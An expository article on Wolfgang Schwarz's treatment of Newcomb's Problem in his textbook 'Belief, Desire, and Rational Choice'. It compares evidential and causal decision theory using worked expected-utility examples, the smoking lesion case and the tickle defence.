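# Newcomb's Problem in Wolfgang Schwarz's "Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice"

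## The textbook and its two definitions of expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The standard answer is that a rational agent picks the act with the greatest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that each outcome would result if the agent performed the act, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The two theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree about Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle from 1960 in which a very reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on which choice it predicted.

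Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, presents this dispute in chapter 9 of his free online textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The book began as lecture notes for an honours and master's course. In a 2017 blog post, *Decision theory notes*, Schwarz reported writing the first draft in four months. In 2022 he made many small changes, announced in the blog post *Revised decision theory notes*, and put the LaTeX source on GitHub. The University of Edinburgh still runs the course, *Belief, Desire and Rational Choice*, which is open to fourth-year undergraduates in 2026/27 with Schwarz as organiser.

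More than one version of chapter 9 is online. An undated PDF, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, has a black box in Newcomb's Problem where the web version has a blue one. Some of the analogies also differ, so accurate quotations from the chapter may not match. The formulas and the numbers in the student example below are the same in both.

The book has eleven chapters. The early ones deal with belief and the middle ones with desire. Schwarz covers both at greater length than is usual in a decision theory textbook, because he thinks the case for maximising expected utility depends on what credences and utilities are. He argues for that principle in Chapter 8 and shows in Chapter 9 that it has two readings.

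### The student who would rather not study

In chapter 1 of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz divides a decision into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. The states are the outside circumstances that determine which outcome each act would lead to. An outcome must specify everything the agent cares about. A decision matrix has a row for each act, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell.

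Suppose someone finds a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. A good meal has utility 1, death −100 and going hungry −1. The finder's credence that the mushroom is a paddy straw is 0.8, credence being a measure of confidence that runs from 0 to 1. Eating it then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it has −1, so the finder should stay hungry. In general, if act A leads to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ,

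EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ)

where U stands for utility and Cr for credence.

Sometimes we can choose between two acts without calculating their expected utilities, because one dominates the other, meaning that it has the better outcome in every state. Schwarz imagines a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and draws up the matrix below. The utilities come from chapter 9.

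| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Pass, no fun (1) | Fail, no fun (−8) |
| Don't study | Pass, fun (5) | Fail, fun (−2) |

Not studying is better in both columns. It therefore has the higher expected utility whatever credence p the student gives to passing, as long as p is the same in both rows. The difference is 6 − 2p, which is never less than 4.

The mistake is to use the same p in both rows. Studying makes a pass more likely, so "will pass" should get more weight in the top row than in the bottom one. Schwarz makes the student 90% confident of passing after studying and 20% confident of passing without it:

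- Study: 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1
- Don't study: 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6

Now studying has a slightly higher expected utility than having fun. If studying raised the credence in passing to only 0.8, having fun would have the higher expected utility, since the break-even point is about 0.82.

Another way to repair the matrix is to choose better states, which Schwarz leaves as an exercise. One solution uses three states, in which the student will pass either way, will pass only by studying, or will fail either way. With credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected utilities are again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Not studying no longer dominates, because in the second state it has a utility of −2, while studying has a utility of 1.

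### Independent in which sense?

The states in the student's first matrix were not independent of the acts. In chapter 9 Schwarz distinguishes three kinds of independence. States and acts are logically independent if every combination of them is possible. The student's first matrix meets this condition, so logical independence cannot be enough. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if supposing the act makes no difference to the agent's credence in the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains.

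Requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, while requiring causal independence leads to CDT. The original matrix violates both requirements, because studying is evidence of passing and also helps cause it. The example therefore shows that a rule is needed, but not which rule is right. Supporters of each theory accuse the other side of repeating the student's mistake.

Suppose instead that the student believes that people who choose to study tend to be people who would have passed anyway. Studying tonight cannot turn the student into such a person, so the three states in the repaired matrix are still causally independent of the acts. But they are no longer probabilistically independent, because choosing to study would be a sign of being in the first column. A supporter of CDT can still use this matrix with one set of credences for both rows, while a supporter of EDT needs a different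 set for each row.

### Two kinds of supposition

The student's sum with 0.9 and 0.2 already contains a more flexible method. Instead of hunting for independent states, the agent lets the credences vary with the act. This gives the evidential formula:

EUₑ(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁/A) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ/A)

Here Cr(S/A) is the agent's credence in S on the supposition that A is true. It is an ordinary conditional probability, equal to the credence in S and A together divided by the credence in A.

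CDT has a formula of the same shape, with a double stroke:

EU꜀(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁//A) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ//A)

Cr(S//A) is the agent's credence in S on the supposition that A *were* true. Grammarians call this kind of supposition subjunctive, and they call supposing that A *is* true indicative. Schwarz explains the contrast with Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons. Suppose, indicatively, that Germany did have such weapons in 1944. We still know that Hitler never used any, so we conclude that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Now suppose, subjunctively, that Germany *had* succeeded in 1944. Knowing Hitler's character, we conclude that he would probably have used the weapons and might have won the war.

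Indicative and subjunctive supposition of the same proposition hold different things fixed. In indicative supposition, the agent adds the proposition to their other beliefs and makes the smallest changes that restore consistency. In subjunctive supposition, the agent imagines a world that closely resembles ours up to the relevant time, departs from it just enough to let the event happen, and then unfolds by the usual laws. Anything the agent takes to be an effect of the event may change. Schwarz introduces the distinction in chapter 2 of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with the example of *Hamlet*. If Shakespeare didn't write it, someone else did, since the play exists, but if Shakespeare hadn't written it, there would very likely be no such play.

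Presented this way, the two theories have much in common. *Supposition and Choice*, a paper on the same dispute, defines expected value in a way that is neutral between them. On this definition, you revise your beliefs to accommodate the act, then consider how good things would be. The theories differ over which kind of revision to use.

Schwarz admits in the textbook that the causal formula leaves a gap. An agent can calculate Cr(S/A) from credences they already have, but there is no such recipe for Cr(S//A), which depends on the laws of nature and on particular facts about the situation. It is also not obvious that the formula always agrees with the older definition of CDT, which uses causally independent states. Schwarz says that proving that they agree would require a fuller account of both causal independence and subjunctive supposition, and that decision theorists have proposed many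 versions of CDT that may not be equivalent.

### Three points in favour of EDT

Before the textbook reaches any case that divides the theories, Schwarz credits EDT with three advantages.

EDT does not need the notion of cause. Probabilistic independence can be defined exactly in terms of credences, whereas philosophers have long found causation hard to define, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. Avoiding the notion is an advantage only if rational choice can do without it. Supporters of CDT deny that it can, so they consider the omission a defect.

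A weightier argument comes from the theory of desire in chapter 5 of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which Schwarz takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory any proposition can have a utility, including a proposition that leaves a lot open. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = U(A)·Cr(A/A or B) + U(B)·Cr(B/A or B)

Say a picnic will be in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park, and you prefer them in that order. You learn that it won't be in Cedar Park. If you think Buckeye Park is very unlikely, you should be nearly as pleased as if you had heard it was in Alder Park. The axiom gives this result because it weights each possibility by its probability, given that one of the two is true.

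The same axiom applies to acts. If exactly one of the states S₁, S₂ and so on must be true, act A can be split into "A and S₁", "A and S₂" and so on. The utility of A is then the average of the utilities of these pieces, weighted by the credences Cr(S₁/A), Cr(S₂/A) and so on. If each piece settles everything the agent cares about, its utility is the utility of the corresponding outcome, and the average becomes the evidential formula. An act's evidential expected utility is therefore the same as its utility, or desirability.

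So under EDT, a rational agent never chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one. Supporters of CDT have to say that rational agents sometimes do, and Schwarz grants that EDT is, on the face of it, more plausible here.

The derivation is sound, but a supporter of CDT can still resist its conclusion. In the picnic example, utility measures how pleased you would be to *learn* something, which is its news value. One can accept Jeffrey's axiom as a theory of news value while denying that news value should guide choice. In the undated PDF, Schwarz notes that even causal decision theorists tend to accept the equation for splitting up a proposition. A supporter of CDT can also question a step in the argument as Schwarz first gives it, in chapter 8 of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where it defends maximising expected utility in general. That version infers Cr(S/A) = Cr(S) from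 the premise that the states are independent of the acts. The inference holds for probabilistic independence but can fail for causal independence. Schwarz calls the conclusion, that rational agents do what they most desire to do, "seemingly innocuous", and warns that chapter 9 will challenge it.

The remaining advantage is convenience. With conditional credences, an agent can drop the states and ask only how likely each outcome is, given the act. In Schwarz's example, you choose between £10 for sure and a coin flip for £20 or nothing, and nobody flips the coin if you take the £10. The states are hard to specify, since taking the £10 means there is no toss to come up heads or tails. The calculation is easy without them. If utility goes by money, the first option has an expected utility of 10 and the second has 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, so they tie. This helps students but is a weak reason to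 prefer EDT, because later in the chapter Schwarz also gives CDT a state-free formula, with the double stroke in place of the single one. EDT still has the advantage that its credences are easier to access.

### What would the world be like if you chose otherwise?

Schwarz's blog post *Why would you do that?* (2019) is also about the gap in the causal formula. The textbook leaves the verdict on Newcomb's Problem to the reader, but on the blog Schwarz calls taking both boxes "clearly the right answer" and is unimpressed by the alleged counterexamples to CDT. Schwarz's worry is about how exactly to formulate the theory.

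An agent evaluating an act they will not perform has to consider worlds in which they perform it. One known difficulty concerns determinism. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a world where the agent acts differently must have a different past or different laws, and Schwarz thinks either option leads to trouble. The post is mainly about a difficulty Schwarz had not seen anyone discuss, which concerns the agent's motives. Suppose you have every reason to choose B. If you chose A instead, would you have different beliefs and desires, or would you choose A against all your reasons, through some glitch in the brain?

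Suppose that if you had chosen differently, your motives would have been different too. You are afraid of heights and sensibly stay away from a cliff edge. In the worlds where you walk up to it, you are not afraid, and you may well prefer those worlds to the actual one. CDT would then imply that you should have gone to the edge, as if you could switch off the fear at will. More generally, if your choice fits your motives in every imagined world, you would maximise expected utility whatever you chose, but surely it is possible to choose badly.

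If instead your motives would stay the same, you would find yourself walking towards a cliff that frightens you, for no reason you can make out. You would probably turn round at once and perhaps see a doctor. Nobody has such worlds in mind when asking how good it would be to go to the edge. Giving each answer some probability only combines the problems.

This difficulty matters little for many choices. For example, a fair coin has the same chance of landing heads whatever made you toss it. But the difficulty is serious when the value of an act depends on the agent's state of mind.

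A commenter whom Schwarz addresses as Dmitri suggested a remedy. When we ask what would have happened if someone had worn a pink shirt today, we assume that shirts don't suddenly change colour at noon, so we imagine the person putting on a pink one in the morning. We might likewise assume that people act for reasons, and that those reasons last until the act is complete. You would then walk to the cliff edge without turning back. Schwarz found much of this plausible but remained uneasy about cases where you have no reason to go and strong reasons to stay away. He could not see what you would say if someone stopped you on the path and asked why you were going.

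## Newcomb's Problem and the case for taking both boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you face a transparent box with £1,000 in it and a blue box whose contents you cannot see. You can take only the blue box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. Last night, without your knowledge, a demon scanned your brain to predict your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Many people have had this choice before you, and the demon has almost always predicted correctly. You care only about getting as much money as possible.

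Most philosophers know the problem through Robert Nozick, who published a paper on it in 1969. Nozick tried it on friends and students, and nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, cites this remark alongside a later survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. About 55% of the respondents took a side, and of those who did, about 60% were two-boxers and 40% one-boxers.

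### The two calculations

| | £1,000,000 in blue box | £0 in blue box |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

The demon filled the box or left it empty last night, and nothing you do now can change that. The states are therefore causally independent of the acts, so CDT allows the same credences in both rows. Let q be your credence that the million is there, and let utility go by money:

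- One-boxing: 1,000,000q
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly £1,000, whatever q is. A causal decision theorist doesn't even need to ask how reliable the demon is.

Under EDT the credences vary with the act, because your choice is evidence of what the demon predicted. Suppose you are 95% confident that she predicted correctly, whichever choice you make. Then:

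- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 950,000
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.95 = 51,000

The demon doesn't have to be nearly this accurate for EDT to favour one-boxing. If her accuracy is p, one-boxing has an evidential expected utility of 1,000,000p and two-boxing has 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. These are equal when p is 0.5005, so EDT favours one-boxing whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%. The threshold is low because the possible £1,000,000 is a thousand times the guaranteed £1,000. If the transparent box held £900,000, the threshold would be 95%.

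### The arguments for each choice

The case for one-boxing in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* starts with the results of previous players. Almost all the one-boxers left with a million, while most of the two-boxers left with a thousand. Practical rationality means pursuing your goals in light of your beliefs. Here your only goal is money, you believe that one-boxers get a million, and you can choose whether to be one.

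The simplest argument for two-boxing is that the contents of the blue box are already settled, and you get them either way. You control only whether you also get the £1,000 in the transparent box, and you would rather have it than not. In a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives the principle behind this argument, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. He also discusses two puzzles in which CDT itself seems to violate attractive principles about sequences of choices. Both are from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT.

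Another argument for two-boxing, which Schwarz traces to Nozick, involves a friend who has seen inside the blue box and agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. If the box is empty, she will signal that you should take both, so that you get at least £1,000. If it contains the million, she will give the same signal, because £1,001,000 is more than £1,000,000. You trust her and already know what she will advise, so you can take both boxes without looking for the signal, and you can do the same if you have no such friend.

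Schwarz explains why we should listen to the imaginary friend by using a distinction from the textbook's first chapter, between what you should do in light of all the facts and what you should do in light of your beliefs. Suppose miners are trapped in one of two shafts, floodwater is coming, and you can block one shaft or neither. In light of all the facts, you should block the shaft with the miners in it. But you don't know which one that is, so it is arguably best to block neither. We need expected utility for cases like this, where we can't tell which act is best in light of all the facts. In Newcomb's Problem, we can tell that two-boxing is best in light of all the facts, whatever they are, yet under EDT you should one-box. Schwarz credits this version of the argument to Jack Spencer and Ian Wells.

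Schwarz's 2018 blog post *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* applies the same idea to morality. In this version, the boxes contain units of moral good instead of pounds, and the person choosing wants only what is morally best. According to objective consequentialism, people ought to do whatever would in fact lead to the best outcome, so she knows that she ought to take both boxes. Under EDT, however, she would be irrational to do so. Schwarz admits that this is not a contradiction, but he finds it unappealing and thinks it counts against any theory that favours one-boxing.

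Ahmed responds by denying that any act is best in light of all the facts. If the facts include what you are going to do, the probabilities conditional on your doing something else may be undefined, in which case EDT cannot compare the two acts. An evidentialist can use this reply to dismiss the all-the-facts argument, but the argument about the friend is harder to dismiss because she needs to know only what is in the box.

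### Better-informed advice

In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a 2021 post about Ahmed's book, Schwarz looks for the principle that makes the friend's advice worth taking. He calls it General Preference Reflection. Under this principle, if you prefer A to B conditional on each possible answer to a question, you should also prefer A to B without knowing the answer. In Newcomb's Problem, the question is what the blue box contains. You prefer two-boxing conditional on either answer, so you should prefer it now.

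Someone who violates the principle may make plans they cannot carry out. Suppose you register a choice of one box, and the demon then opens it and lets you switch for £10. An evidentialist would most like to choose one box and stick to it. But once the box is open, taking both is better by £1,000 under either theory, so they will pay the £10 and switch.

In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the demon threatens to show you what is in the blue box before you choose, unless you pay her £100,000. According to EDT, you should pay. If you see the contents, you will take both boxes whatever they are. Expecting to take both is evidence that the blue box is empty, so with a 95% reliable demon, refusing to pay has an expected utility of 51,000. If you pay, you will choose without knowing the contents and take only the blue box, which has an expected utility of 950,000 − 100,000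 = 850,000. An evidentialist should pay anything up to £899,000 to avoid seeing the contents. A causalist would let the demon open the box and then take both.

This looks absurd, but it is not a decisive objection to EDT. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses almost the same case and points out that evidentialists end up richer on average than causalists even after paying. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also think the case counts only weakly against EDT. The evidentialist is paying to stop a later self from making what now looks like a bad choice, which is a recognisable reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is worse that EDT can lead someone to pay to spoil a signal when no later choice depends on it.

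Ahmed attacks General Preference Reflection with an example. You are going into battle tomorrow and can spend your money on armour or on drink. You should buy armour, because it would greatly improve your chance of surviving, which matters to you much more than drink. Now a time traveller offers to tell you whether you will survive. If you learn that you will die, armour seems a waste of money. If you learn that you will live, it also seems a waste, since you will live anyway. Ahmed concludes that you should buy drink whichever answer you get. But then you would prefer drink given either answer and armour without an answer, and the principle would be false.

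Schwarz thinks Ahmed is wrong about what you should do on learning that you will die. If you then decide on drink, you should expect to die without armour, quite possibly from a blow that armour would have stopped, so you have reason to think you are making a mistake. If you decide on armour instead, you should expect to die wearing it, and drink starts to look better. Deciding on either one gives you reason to favour the other, so you have no settled preference for drink.

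If you learn that you will survive, the answer depends on whether you mind being injured. If you do, armour is still worth buying. If you care only about survival and drink, you could settle on either choice without regretting it. In such cases Schwarz is inclined to pick the better of the stable choices, which here is the drink. He therefore agrees with Ahmed about this half of the example, at least when injuries don't matter, and his defence depends on the other half.

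That defence will not persuade an evidentialist, who can say that armour is no use to someone who is certain to die. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the armour will divide in the same way as their intuitions about the boxes, in which case the example would not help settle the dispute. He also accepts that the principle fails if "prefer" means "would be more pleased to learn". He uses it to mean "regard as more worth choosing", but for an evidentialist the two are equivalent. He vaguely remembers working out a proof that CDT always satisfies the principle, but can no longer find it. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that standard CDT satisfies a related principle, Desire Reflection, and that standard EDT does not.

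### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The example of the friend doesn't explain why one-boxers end up richer. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the two-boxer replies that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class wouldn't make you rich. A one-boxer who got £1,000,000 could have got £1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who got £1,000 would have got nothing by taking only one. One-boxers end up richer because they had better options, not because they chose better.

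Wells has an example that is closer to Newcomb's Problem. An observer puts the million in the box if you have blue eyes and leaves it empty if you don't. Suppose that blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers will be far richer, yet nobody thinks that you should take one box if you already know the colour of your eyes. An evidentialist can agree, because once you know your eye colour, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, whereas in Newcomb's Problem it does. The example shows that riches can be a poor guide to rationality, but not whether they are in Newcomb's Problem.

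Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, questions whether the poor two-boxers had no chance of a million. Jones can press button M, which pays nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain looks for a pattern that always comes before a decision to press M, and sometimes before a decision to press O. If the chip finds the pattern, Black arranges for both buttons to pay an extra million. Jones never has the pattern, presses O and gets $1,000. Nobody stopped him from pressing M, and Black had made sure that nobody could press M without getting the million, so Jones seems to have had an opportunity to get it. The argument depends on a disputed view from the free will debate, that Black can take away an opportunity just by standing ready to intervene. Someone who rejects that view can still reply that the poor two-boxers had no chance of a million.

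Schwarz's 2021 post *Why ain'cha rich?* tries to turn the argument against EDT, using a bet devised by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win. An evidentialist bets on the Red Sox either way, preferring a gain of $2 to a gain of $1 and a loss of $1 to a loss of $2. Someone who always does this averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1, a loss of $0.70 a game. Someone who always bets on the Yankees averages 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, a gain of $0.70. According to Arntzenius and Schwarz, CDT favours the Yankees.

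Ahmed and Price (2011) reject the example in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. The evidentialist argues that we should compare people who have heard the same thing from the predictor. Red Sox backers gain more among those told they will win, and lose less among those told they will lose. Schwarz replies that this means judging each bet by its average return given the agent's evidence and the bet itself, which is how EDT judges it. The argument therefore assumes the theory it is meant to support.

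Wells shows that the causalist's side of the comparison is shaky too. Under CDT, betting on the Yankees is better only if your credence that they will win is above two-thirds. Suppose you are told that you will lose your bet. If you expect to bet on the Yankees, you must conclude that they will lose, so you should switch to the Red Sox. But if you then expect to bet on the Red Sox, you must conclude that the Yankees will win, so you should switch back. A causalist who thinks about their own choice will therefore not always bet on the Yankees and cannot count on the average gain of $0.70.

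### What counts as the same choice?

Suppose Schwarz gives a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz says that comparing people's winnings is relevant only when they had the same options.

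For Schwarz, two people face the same choice only if everything relevant that is outside their control is the same for both. In Newcomb's Problem this includes the contents of the blue box, and among people whose blue boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. For Ahmed, two people face the same choice if they have the same information when they choose. All the players then belong in one group, in which one-boxers do better. Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) sort the cases in a third way. They hold that people should choose what would be best as the output of their decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted.

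In his essay for the 2018 collection, Ahmed counts something as an opportunity if your confidence in it depends on what you currently intend to do. Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into believing that hard work will make them rich. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer propose a different measure of success, the wealth people create in the long run rather than the wealth they have.

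Ahmed complains that two-boxers cannot justify holding the contents of the box fixed without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but adds that Ahmed has no such justification for sorting people by their information, and that supporters of FDT have none for their method either. He concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question. One-boxers therefore lose their most popular argument, but two-boxers also cannot use the Yankees bet as evidence for CDT.

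Some philosophers still hope to find a fair contest between evidentialists and causalists. In one devised by Wells, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit. A light gives some information about both the contents and what a predictor expected you to do. It is set up so that an evidentialist who looks at it will always want to pay the $3,000. The evidentialist foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. On average, evidentialists lose $1,000 a round and causalists gain $1,000, although the coin gives everyone the same odds. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which this is true. He separates four problems that the story might describe and argues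 that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each.

Causalists also seem to lose some contests. In one that Spencer adapts from his work with Wells, you can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box she expected you not to take. If she expected you to take the envelope, she tossed a coin to decide which box to put the $100 in. A causalist who is undecided between the boxes values each at $50, so she passes up the envelope and almost always finds her box empty. Spencer thinks the players in this contest have equal opportunities on both Ahmed's definition and the two-boxer's.

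Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that evidentialists cannot consistently rely on such comparisons at all. In his game, you see the result of a fair coin toss and then announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the result hears your announcement and guesses how the coin landed. She has already predicted, almost infallibly, what you would announce after heads and after tails. If your announcement gives her no information, or surprises her, she guesses at random.

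After heads, everyone should say "Up", which pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if she doesn't. After tails, an evidentialist says "Down", because someone who says "Down" can expect 44 and someone who says "Up" can expect 34. But this policy lets the demon infer the result of the toss from the answer, so the evidentialist gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Some causalists, including Gallow, have a theory that favours "Up" after tails as well. The answer then reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon has to guess, and the average rises to 127.

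This result depends on the large prize of 400, which is available only after heads, when both theories give the same advice. If the prize were below 60, the evidentialists would be richer on average, though neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson does not offer the game as an argument against EDT, and doesn't think it vindicates Gallow's theory, whose followers still earn less in Newcomb's Problem.

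## The smoking case and other choices that only give evidence

People have different intuitions about Newcomb's Problem, and its demon is imaginary, so supporters of CDT have looked for more ordinary cases in which EDT gives advice that almost everyone rejects. The best-known case is about smoking.

In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both cancer and a desire to smoke, in which case smoking itself would be harmless. They were wrong, but in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, chapter 9 of the textbook, Schwarz asks what someone who believed them should do. He calls such cases medical Newcomb problems in the chapter, and on his blog he calls this one Smoking Lesion.

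| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

You are sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but you think it is a sign of the gene. Your credence that you will get cancer is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. Under EDT:

- Smoking: −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7
- Not smoking: −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2

The web version and the undated PDF of *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* both have 0.2 instead of the correct 0.8 in the second line. The error doesn't change the result, because the number is multiplied by a utility of 0.

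EDT therefore favours not smoking, and would do so whenever smoking raised your credence in cancer by more than 0.1. Under CDT the credences must be the same in both rows, because smoking has no effect on whether you get cancer. If your credence in cancer is c, smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 10c and not smoking has −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

The tobacco companies assumed that people who believed their story would go on smoking. An evidentialist with these credences would stop, just as if smoking caused cancer. Schwarz finds this odd. By not smoking you can avoid learning that you probably have the gene, but you can't make it less likely that you have it, and you give up something you enjoy.

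### Good news and good outcomes

Schwarz draws the general lesson that EDT favours the act that would be the best news, while CDT favours the act that would bring about the best outcome. In Newcomb's Problem, you should be delighted to learn that you will take only one box, but taking only that box does not put the million in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same contrast between "auspicious" and "efficacious" acts. It also reports Brian Hedden's view that CDT favours acts that would have good outcomes if you performed them. He thinks it is not quite accurate to say that CDT favours acts with good effects, because an outcome can include things the act didn't cause. In the smoking case, the −9 for smoking includes a cancer that smoking didn't cause.

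### The tickle defence

Supporters of EDT reply that a realistic smoker would not have the credences in the example. Their argument, the tickle defence, assumes that the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. You can feel whether you have this desire. If you have it, you already have evidence that you carry the gene, and acting on the desire gives you no further evidence. If you don't, you already have evidence that you lack the gene, and smoking wouldn't change that. So once you have taken the desire or its absence into account, your credence that you will get cancer is the same whether or not you smoke.

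Suppose feeling the desire makes you 80% confident that you will get cancer. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of −7, and not smoking has −8. If you don't feel the desire and are only 20% confident, the figures are −1 and −2. EDT now favours smoking by 1 in both cases, as CDT does.

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells extended this defence to Newcomb's Problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Eells assumed that the predictor's success and a rational person's choice have a common cause, which works through that person's beliefs and desires. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from their choice, so EDT favours taking both boxes. If Eells is right, the smoking case doesn't refute EDT, but one-boxers can no longer use EDT to justify their choice.

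Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) describes an obstacle that Brian Skyrms found. It concerns an evidentialist who keeps moving towards whichever choice currently has the higher expected utility. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice gives her less evidence about the box. At first one-boxing looks much better, so she moves towards it. When she is nearly certain to one-box, her choice gives so little evidence that two-boxing looks better, and she moves back. She gets stuck just short of certainty that she will one-box, where her choice makes a difference of only 0.001 to her credence that the box contains the million.

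Huttegger's solution is to let the evidence weaken as the agent learns about her own inclinations, even if she remains undecided. It keeps weakening at the point where she would otherwise have got stuck, so she ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger calls the proposal modest. EDT and CDT still conflict when people expect not to be fully effective as agents.

### Do rational people know what they want?

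*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz's 2021 blog post on Ahmed's book, examines the tickle defence. The defence assumes that the gene works by causing a desire, and that you know your own desires. Bas van Fraassen challenged the assumption about the gene by imagining a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that your real options are then to try to smoke or not to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT favours trying. Schwarz thinks this reply is right.

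Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that you know your own desires. Ahmed suggests that you couldn't apply decision theory without this knowledge. Schwarz answers that decision theory only requires you to choose an act that maximises expected utility, given your actual beliefs and desires. You could always do this without knowing what they are, much as people can speak grammatically without knowing the rules. Many popular psychological theories also hold that unknown desires drive some of our behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis objected in 1981 that some agents may lack the self-knowledge Eells requires.

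Ahmed also suggests that you would discover your desire while deciding, because becoming confident that you will smoke would reveal it. Schwarz thinks the discovery would come too late. If you are certain that you will smoke, you have already decided, and the evidential expected utility of not smoking is undefined. If you are only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news.

Schwarz then builds a case in which the tickle defence fails. He wants the gene to make people smoke by making it rational for them to do so, without assuming that CDT is correct. In Smoking Lesion 2, you believe that the gene causes cancer and, separately, an overwhelming desire to smoke. People with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than not smoke and stay healthy, so smoking is rational for them even under EDT. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but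 you don't know that. You slightly prefer to smoke, and you strongly prefer not to get cancer.

You believe that everyone with the gene smokes, so if you don't smoke, you can be confident that you lack it. EDT therefore favours not smoking, while CDT favours smoking.

Smoking Lesion 2 also avoids another of Ahmed's arguments. Suppose you know that smoking would be bad news and that, if you abstain, this will be your reason. Abstaining is then evidence only that you tend to follow EDT, not evidence about the gene, so smoking wasn't bad news after all. But in Smoking Lesion 2 you don't know that smoking would be bad news, because you don't know whether you have the overwhelming desire.

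Schwarz says he is "not fully convinced" that the case is coherent, though it looks all right to him. An earlier example, from Abram Demski's 2017 post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, suggests a reason for doubt. Half of all robots value smoking at 10 and the other half at −1. A hunter destroys every smoke-loving robot, whether or not it smokes, and all robots value being destroyed at −100. The robots calculate with their own utilities but don't know what those utilities are. If smoke-lovers smoked freely, smoking would be a sign that the hunter was coming, so under EDT they hardly ever smoke. Under CDT they smoke, because abstaining wouldn't save them.

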